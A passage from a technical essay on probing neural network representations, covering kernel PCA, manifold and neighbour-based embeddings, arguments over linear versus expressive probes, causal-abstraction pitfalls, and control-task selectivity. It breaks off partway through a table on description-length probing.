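A helix combines a straight line with a circle, and here several circles share one line. Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activations to 100 ordinary principal components and fitted the weights with linear regression.

To test the fit, they ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation with a reconstruction of the right number's activation. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the right answer, and took the highest value across layers.

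| What replaced the activation | Rise in the score for the right answer |
|---|---|
| The complete activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| Helix, nine functions | 7.21 |
| The circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a, nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix did better than the same number of principal components, even though principal components capture the most variance. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the flexibility of nine functions doesn't explain the result by itself. The principal components did better on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, which suggests that GPT-J also represents numbers in ways the helix doesn't capture.

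The frequency analysis was fragile. The pattern with period 2 appeared with 360 numbers but not with 361. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept the pattern because it mattered in the replacement tests and individual units later in the network responded to it.

A linear probe would have detected the numbers, because fifty principal components predicted their values with an R² of 0.997. Fifty random coordinates would reach only about 0.5 on 100 numbers. For numbers from 0 to 99, however, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, so rounding the prediction would give the exact number only about a quarter of the time. When Kantamneni and Tegmark used this linear fit to add numbers, they got under 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got over 80%.

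The repeating patterns supply the missing precision. A probe for the cosine and sine with period 10 recovers the last digit, and one for period 2 recovers whether the number is even. These readouts are also linear, but an analyst who probed only for the number's value would not have found them.

### A concentric code that linear probes miss

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that a linear probe fails to decode. They trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a single activation vector. The task was to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order.

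The smallest networks stored all the symbols in the same directions but at different magnitudes, so the vector was roughly a sum in which each later symbol had a smaller multiplier. To repeat the sequence, the network output the symbol with the largest multiplier, received it back as input, subtracted it from the sum and did the same for the next symbol. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removed one layer at a time.

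A version with one unit shows why a linear probe fails. Let each of three symbols be +1 or −1, with multipliers 1, 0.4 and 0.16, so that

h = s₁ + 0.4s₂ + 0.16s₃

The sign of h gives the first symbol. The second symbol is +1 when h is 1.56, 1.24, −0.44 or −0.76, and −1 when h is 0.76, 0.44, −1.24 or −1.56, so no single threshold on h can separate the two values. A polynomial probe would need degree 3 for the second symbol, 7 for the third and 511 for the ninth. An RBF kernel would need a bandwidth small enough to detect the ninth symbol's contribution, which is less than a thousandth of the first symbol's.

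In networks with 64 units, Csordás and colleagues found that a linear probe recovered 1% of sequences, a multilayer probe 4%, and a probe that removed one symbol at a time 97%. The linear probe recovered 89% in networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs back, because those networks stored the symbols more linearly. Its 1% result was therefore not caused by poor training of the probe.

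They had found the code by hypothesizing about the mechanism. After linear edits to the small networks failed, they noticed that the networks' internal gates closed gradually over the sequence, which would shrink each new symbol. An edit based on this idea changed a chosen symbol correctly 87% of the time, compared with 1% or less for the linear edits. They would not have found the code with a general-purpose probe. The multilayer probe's 4% suggests that standard kernel PCA would also have done poorly, although they did not test it.

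This code appeared only in small networks on an artificial task. In networks with 1,024 units, a linear probe recovered 99% of sequences. The same edit also worked 94% of the time in those networks, so the edit's success alone doesn't show that a network lacks a linear code.

### Coordinates built from neighbours

Kernel PCA compares every pair of activations with a fixed formula. Several other nonlinear methods start from each activation's nearest neighbours, assuming that short distances are reliable even when the data lie on a curved surface.

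Isomap links each point to its k nearest neighbours and measures the distance between two points as the length of the shortest path along these links. It then looks for coordinates whose straight-line distances match the path lengths. The calculation is the same as in kernel PCA, with −½ times the squared path length in place of the kernel. Isomap straightens an open curve, so position along a spiral can become a single coordinate that a linear probe reads directly. Kernel PCA with standard kernels does poorly on such rolled-up data. But Isomap does not cut open a closed ring, so for seven days evenly spaced around one, its first two coordinates are proportional to cos θ and sin θ.

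Locally linear embedding (LLE) approximates each point as closely as possible by a weighted sum of its neighbours, with weights that add up to one. It then keeps those weights fixed and finds low-dimensional coordinates that minimise the approximation error.

Laplacian eigenmaps give each link a weight wᵢⱼ, which is larger for closer points, and find coordinates y that minimise the sum of wᵢⱼ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖². A constraint on the spread of the coordinates prevents all the points from collapsing into one. The solutions are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights. This method and LLE are both equivalent to kernel PCA with a kernel computed from the data set itself.

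t-SNE turns distances into similarities. The similarity of point j to point i is proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σᵢ²)). The method sets a separate σᵢ for each point so that every point has the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called the perplexity. In the plot, similarity is proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). t-SNE moves the plotted points until the two sets of similarities agree as well as possible. Separating two close neighbours in the plot adds a large penalty, while misplacing two distant points adds little.

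UMAP also builds a weighted graph of neighbours, scaling distances to the density around each point. It then pulls linked points together in the plot and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart.

### What the choice of method means for a probe

Kernel PCA has a formula for projecting new activations, but most of the neighbour methods need an approximation or a new optimisation for each one. Embedding the test activations along with the training ones would avoid this, but it would make the probe's score unreliable, as it does with kernel PCA.

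| Method | New activations | Large distances | Neighbourhood setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel PCA, RBF kernel | exact formula | differences fade beyond a few bandwidths | bandwidth σ |
| Isomap | approximate extensions | keeps them, measured along the data | k; too many links create shortcuts |
| LLE | can reuse the neighbours' weights | does not aim to keep them | k; uneven density distorts the result |
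| Laplacian eigenmaps | approximate extensions | does not aim to keep them | k and the link weights |
| t-SNE | no formula in the standard version | mostly loses them | perplexity |
| UMAP | software fits them to the existing plot | mostly loses them | number of neighbours |

Large distances matter when the probe predicts a quantity such as a date. If the coordinates keep the dates in order only within small neighbourhoods, no single weight vector will fit the whole range. For classification, losing the large distances may do no harm if each class stays together.

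Isomap can fail if each point is linked to too many neighbours. On a spiral with points 0.2 apart along the curve and successive turns 1 apart, the eight nearest neighbours of a point away from the centre all lie on its own turn, so the shortest paths follow the curve. With twelve neighbours, some links jump to the next turn, and the shortest paths no longer measure position along the spiral.

Using too few neighbours causes the opposite problem. Suppose a data set has 20 activations for each day of the week, in seven tight clusters. If each activation is linked to its ten nearest neighbours, every link stays within a day, and Isomap has no path from Monday to Tuesday. With 20 neighbours, each activation must link to at least one from another day, because its own day has only 19 others. The graph may then form a ring, but the analyst's choice of 20 neighbours forced the links between days.

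### How a plot can create or destroy clusters

Six points on a line at 0, 1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.2 and 5.2 have almost equal gaps, so they form no real clusters. But linking each point only to its nearest neighbour produces a graph of three separate pairs.

t-SNE with a very low perplexity exaggerates the gaps in the same way. The point at 2.1 has one neighbour at a distance of 1.0 and another at 1.1. At a perplexity of 1.1, about 98% of its similarity goes to the closer one, so a 10% difference in distance becomes a fiftyfold difference in similarity. The plot will tend to show three pairs. At a perplexity of 2, the split is about 60 to 40, which gives the method a reason to keep the chain together. Analysts normally use perplexities between about 5 and 50, but random clumps in larger data sets can separate for the same reason.

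A high perplexity can merge real clusters, and rare classes are most at risk. If a group has ten members and the perplexity is 30, t-SNE has to widen each member's σᵢ until it includes points from other groups.

The sizes of clusters in a t-SNE plot and the gaps between them also mean little. If one isolated cluster is ten times as wide as another but otherwise identical, t-SNE makes the σᵢ of its points ten times larger. The similarities within the two clusters are then the same, so the clusters tend to appear equally large. Moving two well-separated clusters twice as far apart barely changes the similarities, so the plot gives little indication of the true distance.

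A linear probe on these coordinates could find the wrong structure in the weekday circle. If t-SNE split the circle into seven clusters, the probe might identify every day perfectly, but the clusters may not be arranged in the order of the week. The probe could then fail to recover cos θ and sin θ, which were linearly readable from the original activations.

### A ring with a known answer

In one neuroscience study, researchers could check an embedding against an independent measurement. Some neurons in the mouse brain fire most when the animal's head points in a particular direction. In *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit across waking and sleep* (2019), Chaudhuri, Fiete and colleagues analysed recordings from a part of the thalamus that contains many such neurons. They used Isomap to reduce the population's activity to a few dimensions,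 where it formed a ring, and fitted a closed curve to the ring.

Position along this curve closely tracked the measured head direction, although the curve was found without that measurement. The zero point and the sense of rotation were arbitrary because there were no labels to fix them. The same ring appeared during REM sleep, when the head's actual direction could not explain it. During non-REM sleep, the activity left the ring. A supervised probe for head direction would have been hard to train on sleep data, which has no correct labels.

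Ordinary PCA needs more components to describe a ring like this. Suppose that many noiseless neurons cover all directions evenly and that each neuron's response is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 29°. The principal components are then the cosines and sines of θ, 2θ, 3θ and so on. Although a single angle determines every response, the first two components hold only 61% of the variance and the first four hold 90%. Narrower responses would spread the variance over more components. A linear probe could still recover cos θ and sin θ perfectly from the first two, so linear probes can work well even when PCA needs many components to describe the data.

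Curved population activity also appears in the motor cortex. Fortunato, Gallego and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear manifolds underlie neural population activity during behaviour*, found that curved surfaces described recordings from monkeys, mice and humans better than flat ones did, especially in more complex tasks.

### Learning the target and keeping the readout linear

If activations form a curve that linear probes can decode, the analyst needs the right target more than a nonlinear transformation. One option is to compare several proposed shapes. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2026) learns a linear projection of the activations whose distances match those of a proposed shape. For a circle, the target distance between two calendar dates is the straight-line distance between their positions on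 it. The method then measures the mismatch on held-out activations and repeats the process for lines, semicircles, clusters and other shapes.

Tiblias and colleagues found that a circle was the best fit for calendar dates in all three of their main models. When the question was about the season instead of the order of the dates, separate clusters fitted best. The shape can therefore depend on the question as well as the concept. They warn that the scores for different shapes are often close, so they use statistical tests to choose among the shapes.

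Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, learns the shape instead of choosing it from a list. A manifold here is a curve or curved surface of low dimension on which the activations for a concept lie. An ordinary regression probe predicts a fixed target, such as the year z in which a song came out. Modell's Manifold Probe also learns a function f(z), and minimises

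Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f J(f)

where xᵢ is the activation for example i. The first penalty limits the probe's weights, and J(f) penalises functions that bend sharply. The method also requires f to have a mean of zero and a variance of one on the training data, since f = 0 would otherwise give a perfect but useless fit. After finding the best function, the probe looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For fixed penalties, an eigenvalue calculation gives the exact solution.

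The probe then fits a direction uₖ in activation space for each learned function fₖ. Together they trace the estimated manifold:

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

For the idealised weekday circle, the Manifold Probe would learn cos θ and sin θ, up to scale and rotation, and predict both perfectly. A linear probe for the fixed day number could explain only 66% of its variance. The Manifold Probe transforms the label nonlinearly, whereas kernel PCA transforms the activations. The Manifold Probe therefore cannot solve XOR, because any function of a yes-or-no label is only a rescaled version of that label.

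Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b using two data sets. One contained 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the other 17,381 places in the United States with their coordinates. Modell gave the model each name, recorded the activation at the last token, then trained the probe on half of each data set and tested it on the other half.

For the dated works, the most predictable function was almost the year itself, so earlier probes for the year had already found the main linear readout. The probe also found other functions, and Modell combined the first five functions at layer 16 into new ones that each concentrate on a particular period. These separated the decades only roughly, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44 on test data. For the places, the best learned function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, and combinations of 32 functions picked out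 many individual states.

The method assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, which is probably false for release dates. For example, hip-hop songs are all fairly recent, so a readout of genre could help predict a function of the date.

Modell also used the curve for steering. Modell prompted the model for the release year of each of 1,400 test works, 200 from each decade, and added 100·φ(z) to the activation at the end of the title, for one target year z and one layer at a time. The probability that the model answered within two years of the target rose above that of unedited runs. It peaked with edits at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and fell back to the unedited level by layer 20. The model still answered with a year about as often as it did without edits, except when the target was in the 1950s.

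The model's answers therefore depend on information along the estimated curve. Modell compared the edits only with unedited runs, not with edits along a single straight direction for the year. The experiment supports a causal role for the dates but does not show how much the curvature contributed.

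## Decodable information and representational content

Most probing studies measure a probe's accuracy and stop there. If a linear probe can read a property P after kernel PCA, it is tempting to conclude that the network represents P. That conclusion rests on a chain of claims:

1. The probe predicts P on new inputs.
2. The activations contain information about P.
3. The information is in a form that the network's later layers can use.
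4. The later layers do use it.
5. They use it as information about P, and not about something that usually accompanies P.

An accurate probe establishes the first two claims but not the other three.

### Where the inference breaks down

If a probe predicts a label accurately after kernel PCA, the original representation contains information about that label, because kernel PCA cannot add any. This inference holds only for inputs like those in the test set.

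It is less clear whether later layers can use the information. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, as a unit in the next layer does. A probe on RBF kernel PCA coordinates compares each activation with thousands of recorded ones, which the network does not have. Later layers are also nonlinear, so they might compute a similar function. However, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that they do.

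Information that later layers could use may also go unused. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties even when the models could not use those properties for their task. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), this gap between what a probe can predict and what a model uses is perhaps the most important concern about probing.

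Finally, the network may use the information even though P is the wrong description of it. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which a binary code could be decoded from features of numbers in decimal form. This can happen whenever one scheme maps systematically onto another, as disc ownership maps onto disc colour in the Othello network once we know whose turn it is.

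### The case for restricted probes

Researchers who prefer simple probes worry that a powerful one will learn the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who introduced control tasks for probes in 2019, pointed out that an expressive enough probe with enough data could learn any task from a language model's activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* gives the extreme example of systems that feed the output of a frozen image network to a language model and fine-tune the language model to write captions. Treated as a probe, the language model decodes fluent English from the image network, even though the English comes from the language model itself.

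The other argument for linear readouts is that they resemble what later parts of the network can compute. In a transformer, attention and the feedforward layers both begin by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so a linearly readable property is available to them in one step. Neuroscientists make the same argument about the brain, where a single neuron could compute a linear readout as a weighted sum of its inputs.

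This argument is weaker when many layers follow the probed one, because several nonlinear layers can compute far more than a weighted sum. BlueDot's text classifier used its country property even though no linear probe could recover it from the middle layer. An analyst who uses only linear probes can therefore miss information that the network relies on.

### The case for the best available probe

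Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that analysts should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations h and the label Y. If L is the probe's average loss on new data, then

I(h; Y) ≥ H(Y) − L

The gap between the two sides measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones, so a better probe narrows the gap and gives a better estimate. Under this definition, learning the task and finding the information are the same thing, so Hewitt and Liang's worry rests on a false choice.

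By this measure, the activations are exactly as informative as the original sentence. The argument assumes only that no two words in context receive the same activation vector, so that an ideal decoder could recover the sentence. This assumption is mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from perfect probes, but nothing about the network.

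Their own probes did not recover all the information in the activations. They compared BERT's activations with fastText vectors, which ignore context, in eleven languages. For each comparison they trained 50 multilayer probes and kept the best. The probes recovered more information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish, where the label has 3.03 bits of uncertainty, the probe left 0.36 bits unexplained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. In theory BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, since its activations determine which word they belong to. Even the best probes' results therefore depended partly on how hard the information was to extract from a limited sample.

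If the argument for the best probe is right, kernel PCA is just one of many ways to lower the loss, and the analyst should drop it whenever a multilayer probe does better. A gain over a linear probe would show only that the linear probe's estimate of the information was too low.

### What each side concedes

Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make grammatical information easier to extract than it is from the raw sentence, and that simple probes may reveal whether later components can easily use that information. They do not define ease of extraction, but recommend that others do. Hewitt and Liang accept that a multilayer probe is preferable for predicting the links between words because it is more accurate, even though it can also learn arbitrary labels.

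The two sides found some common ground in usable information, which counts only what a stated family of probes can extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) extended it in *Conditional probing* to measure what a layer adds to a simpler baseline. After accounting for what context-free word vectors reveal, they found that properties such as part of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier studies had suggested.

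The analyst still has to choose the family of probes. It can be as large as the data allow if the goal is only to find out whether a property P can be predicted from the activations. But a claim about what the network represents requires a family that matches what the later layers compute, which researchers rarely know.

### Accounts on which content requires use

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they decode brain activity. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) argue that the "decoder's dictum" is false. This is their name for the principle that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. On their working definition, a representation is an internal state that carries information and plays a role in the system because of that information. Decoding tests whether a state carries information,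 but not whether it plays such a role.

Their examples come mostly from vision. Classifiers detect visual motion better from brain scans of V1, an early visual area, than from scans of V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion. One study reported accuracies of 86% for V1 and 65% for V5/MT+. In another study, researchers could not decode the identity of a face from scans of certain areas in macaques, although recordings from single neurons show that these areas represent identity strongly. Decoding accuracy therefore does not show whether an area represents a feature.

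Such studies usually rely on linear classifiers because neuroscientists worry that nonlinear ones can extract information that the brain could not use. Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers are greedy too, because they use any difference between conditions that a weighted sum can detect. Part of the problem is specific to brain scans, which blur together the activity of many neurons. Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, but a probe trained on those activations is just as greedy.

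The preference for linear classifiers draws on an older distinction between explicit and implicit information, which the cognitive scientist David Kirsh analysed in 1990. Whether information is explicit depends on the procedure used to read it out. Retinal cells carry all the visual information that the brain can act on, but later neurons cannot easily use it in that form. The neuroscientists James DiCarlo and David Cox call such information "badly formatted". Others define explicit information as whatever a linear readout can recover. By that definition, kernel PCA can make implicit information explicit, but only for the analyst's probe, which reads coordinates that the network may never compute.

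In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when a language model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform a particular task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a task makes claims about it less general and so less explanatory. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success or failure.

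Even if misrepresentation is not part of the definition, errors are useful for judging a probe. A network that represents P should sometimes get P wrong, and its output should then be wrong in a matching way. If the probe still gives the right answer on those inputs, it is probably not reading the state that the network relies on. Ritchie and colleagues describe a brain study that used this idea. Researchers could decode a shape's category from two visual areas, but decoding from only one of them failed when the person answered incorrectly. Ritchie and colleagues regard even this as insufficient, because an area can carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses.

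### Four hard cases

The notions of information, linear decodability and use give different verdicts on the cases below.

| Case | Information present | Linear probe can read it | Network uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit identity in raw pixels | yes | mostly | yes, but only after further processing |
| Encrypted label stored with its key | yes | no | only if later layers decrypt it |
| Digit identity in an untrained network | yes | yes | no |
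| XOR of unrelated features in a language model | yes | yes, in one report | no known use |

Schölkopf and colleagues' linear classifier recognised most handwritten digits from the principal components of their raw pixels. If such accuracy were enough for representation, an image classifier would represent the digit before its first layer had computed anything. Accounts based on use seem to have the same implication, because the network uses the pixels, and changing a 3 into a 5 changes its answer. A defender of these accounts could reply that representing "3" requires a state common to the many ways of writing it, and that no such state exists at the pixel stage.

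Suppose a layer encrypts a label y, which is +1 or −1, by storing c = y·k, where the key k is +1 or −1 at random. If the layer stores only c, it has no information about y. If it stores both c and k, it has one bit, because y = c·k. This is the XOR problem, so a linear probe fails on the raw activations but succeeds after kernel PCA with the kernel (x·x′)². If the key were the product of 19 random signs, all stored in the layer, a polynomial probe would need degree 20. If the label were encrypted with a modern cipher, no practical kernel would recover it. The mutual information would still be one bit in both cases. On a use-based account of content, whether the layer represents y depends on whether the network ever combines c with the key.

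*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives every input its own activation vector. Pimentel and colleagues' argument therefore applies to an untrained transformer as much as to a trained one. Linear probes can also do well on an untrained network, as Alain and Bengio's did on digits, even though the network had not learned to use the digit's identity.

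In 2024, Samuel Marks reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* that linear probes could read XORs of unrelated features, even though these had no apparent purpose. Marks took statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. Probes trained on LLaMA-2-13B's activations at the final full stop could tell whether a statement began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect for every XOR that Marks tried.

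If the activations contained only one direction for "Alice" and another for "not", no linear probe could do this, so the model must have added something beyond these two directions. Scrambling the model's weights removed the effect but still let probes read "Alice" and "not" separately, so random weights alone do not explain it.

One proposed explanation is interference. The model may compute each feature slightly differently when the other is present. If a and b are the two features, coded as ±1, the activations might be

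h = a·u + b·v + ε·ab·w

where u, v and w are perpendicular directions of length one. With ε = 0.05 and noise of standard deviation 0.02 along w, a probe along w gets the XOR right 99.4% of the time, although the XOR accounts for only about 0.1% of the variance. In Marks's data, too, the XOR appeared only in lower-ranked principal components than the two features themselves.

Another possibility is that some XORs are useful. The word "not" reverses the truth of a statement, so a model might combine it with many other features. That explanation works less well for another pair Marks tested, where one word was "true" or "false" and the other was "banana" or "shed".

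It is unclear how general the effect is. Another researcher ran a similar test on a different model, using "Alice" and the sentiment of product reviews as the two features. Probes reached more than 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. A linear probe can reach 75% without any XOR direction by answering "yes" whenever either feature is present, which is right for three of the four combinations. Logistic regression would not normally learn that rule, because on balanced data it gets a lower loss by giving every case a probability of one half. The 75% could therefore reflect a weak XOR signal or none.

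Marks did not test whether the model uses the XORs. If they are by-products of interference, a linear probe can read a property that the model does not use, so linear decodability does not establish use either. A kernel probe would be even less informative here, because a degree-2 polynomial kernel multiplies the two features itself and would succeed whether or not the model had an XOR direction.

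### When any network matches any algorithm

Researchers often use interventions to find out what information a network uses. In causal abstraction, they compare the network with an algorithm that might describe it. They apply an invertible map φ to a layer's activations and assign some of the resulting coordinates to a variable in the algorithm. They then run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from the second run into the first, invert the map and finish the first run. The test measures how often the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

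If φ is a rotation, the test assumes a linear encoding. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that the network then matches any algorithm for the task perfectly, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No two inputs share an activation vector at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
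- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each input produces a unique activation vector, so φ can act as a lookup table. It can place any variable in the chosen coordinates and, after a swap, map the result to an activation vector that gives the required output. The theorem does not show whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

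Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. In the task, a sentence introduces two people and then says that one gave something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The algorithm's only variable records the order in which the names appear. On test sentences, the trained maps matched the algorithm 100% of the time in randomly initialised models of every size. Those models cannot do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

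However, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so the maps had partly memorised the names. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own as the model trained. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests a linear encoding but say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

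### How far the theorem carries over to kernel PCA

The theorem does not apply directly to kernel PCA, which is not an invertible map because it usually drops components and many points in its coordinate space have no exact pre-image. A larger difference is that Sutter and colleagues trained φ to produce the outputs they wanted, which let it supply computation that the network lacked. Kernel PCA does not use the labels, and the analyst can influence it only through a few settings, whereas a trained map has thousands of adjustable weights or more. Trying 300 combinations of kernel, bandwidth and number of components and keeping the best one transfers at most about eight bits of information from the labels to the map.

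The probe trained after kernel PCA does use the labels. If it receives every RBF component, it can fit any labelling of the training data. As with the theorem, a perfect fit always exists but does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs. With only a few components, the probe can memorise much less, so success on new inputs is harder to attribute to the probe's own learning.

A linear probe may recover a property after kernel PCA, but this does not show that the network uses the property, because the kernel may have computed it, as a polynomial kernel does with XOR.

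### Interventions that join unrelated directions

Interventions are not conclusive even when the maps are linear. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can join a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that controls the output.

Suppose one coordinate records the gender of a sentence's subject, as −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and has no effect on the output. Another coordinate makes the next verb singular at −1 and plural at +1. The "man" and "woman" sentences both have singular subjects, so their activations are (−2, −1) and (2, −1). An analyst replaces the "man" activation's component along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of the "woman" activation and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. The activation moves to (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. Gender seems to control the verb's number, although the network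 contains no connection between the two.

The study found such a link between gender and verb number in Pythia-1b. It also found a direction in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to control whether the model carried a one when adding two-digit numbers. Removing the two-dimensional subspace that contained this direction lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly relied on the subspace for addition, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a removed component.

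### Weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan et al., 2026) separates three claims that researchers often express with the word "represents". A property is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new inputs that resemble the training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still predicts it after the researcher changes the parts of the input that determine it.

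Steerability concerns the effect on the model's behaviour. For a probe with weight vector w, the researcher replaces the activations h with

h + ((new value − old value)/‖w‖²)·w

This shifts the probe's output by the intended amount. The property is steerable if the model then behaves as though the input had the new value. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish measuring a concept with a linear probe from changing it by adding a vector. A theorem unites the two under a suitable measure of angles and lengths, but only at a model's last layer.

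Bhardwaj and colleagues applied their definitions to π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images, the robot's own position and a written instruction. A linear probe at the first layer of the model's language component predicted the share of the task's time remaining, with an R² of 0.95. But when they changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, the probe's output hardly changed, even though the recorded robot was still handling the pear and so was making no progress on the new task. The probe had probably relied on the images rather than the instruction.

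They then trained a second probe at layer 10, using examples with changed instructions that they labelled as showing no progress. This probe responded to the changes, but its R² on ordinary inputs was only 0.33. Part of its success could come from detecting that the instruction did not match the scene, since doing so would help it fit the training labels.

For the steering test, Bhardwaj and colleagues pushed the first-layer activations along the first probe's direction. Probes at later layers did not detect the change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. They conclude that progress is weakly and strongly decodable but not steerable. However, they steered only with the first probe, which did not account for the instruction, and did not test whether the signal found by the second probe steers the robot. The result also does not rule out that the model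 uses progress in some other form.

The first two definitions apply easily to kernel PCA. Ordinary held-out accuracy tests weak decodability, and the analyst can test strong decodability by keeping the components and the probe fixed while changing the inputs. Steering is harder because a curved probe has no single direction to steer along. In the XOR example, the probe reads the product x₁x₂, so flipping the sign of either x₁ or x₂ reverses its output. If the network uses only x₁, flipping x₁ changes the network's behaviour and flipping x₂ does not, although the probe responds to both edits in the same way.

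## Tests that separate the network from the probe

A probe may score well after kernel PCA because the network arranged the activations usefully, the input already contained the answer, the kernel computed it, or the probe memorised its training examples. Analysts can distinguish these explanations by changing the labels, replacing the activations or intervening in the network.

### Control tasks and selectivity

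Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation by giving probes a task with no linguistic content. They took part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 possible tags, and gave every word in the vocabulary one tag at random. The word kept its tag wherever it appeared, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. Their measure is

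selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

They tested it on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Control labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large multilayer probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on real labels but was far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

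To use this test with kernel PCA, the analyst fits both sets of labels with the same kernel, bandwidth, number of components and penalty. An RBF kernel with a narrow bandwidth and many components could memorise words easily if the activations for each word form a cluster.

Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, but it is only useful if the random labels are attached to something that recurs. If each sentence in a data set is unique and gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on held-out sentences, however much it memorised in training. Selectivity then adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy. The control needs to assign labels by whatever the probe might exploit, such as a word, a template or a position in the text.

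*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run leads to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only useful clue. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a successful activation above an unsuccessful one. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled control, by an average of 28 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

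Control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests suggested otherwise. The paper's explanation is that activations can also contain information about the control task. Word identity determines every control label, and a language model's activations usually contain that information.

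The same problem affects comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). The second layer may represent parts of speech better, or it may make individual words harder to recognise. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same activations.

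### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a type of probe and how to train it. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂K bits each if there are K possible values. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂p bits. They retrain after each block, so the total is

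L = t₁·log₂K − log₂p₁(block 2) − log₂p₂(block 3) − …

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one. In Voita and Titov's experiments the first block was 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the amount sent. A probe that needs many examples makes expensive predictions in the early blocks, even if it is accurate by the end.

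They compared real and control labels on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers.

| Layer | Accuracy, real (%) | Accuracy, control (%) | Bits, real | Bits, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
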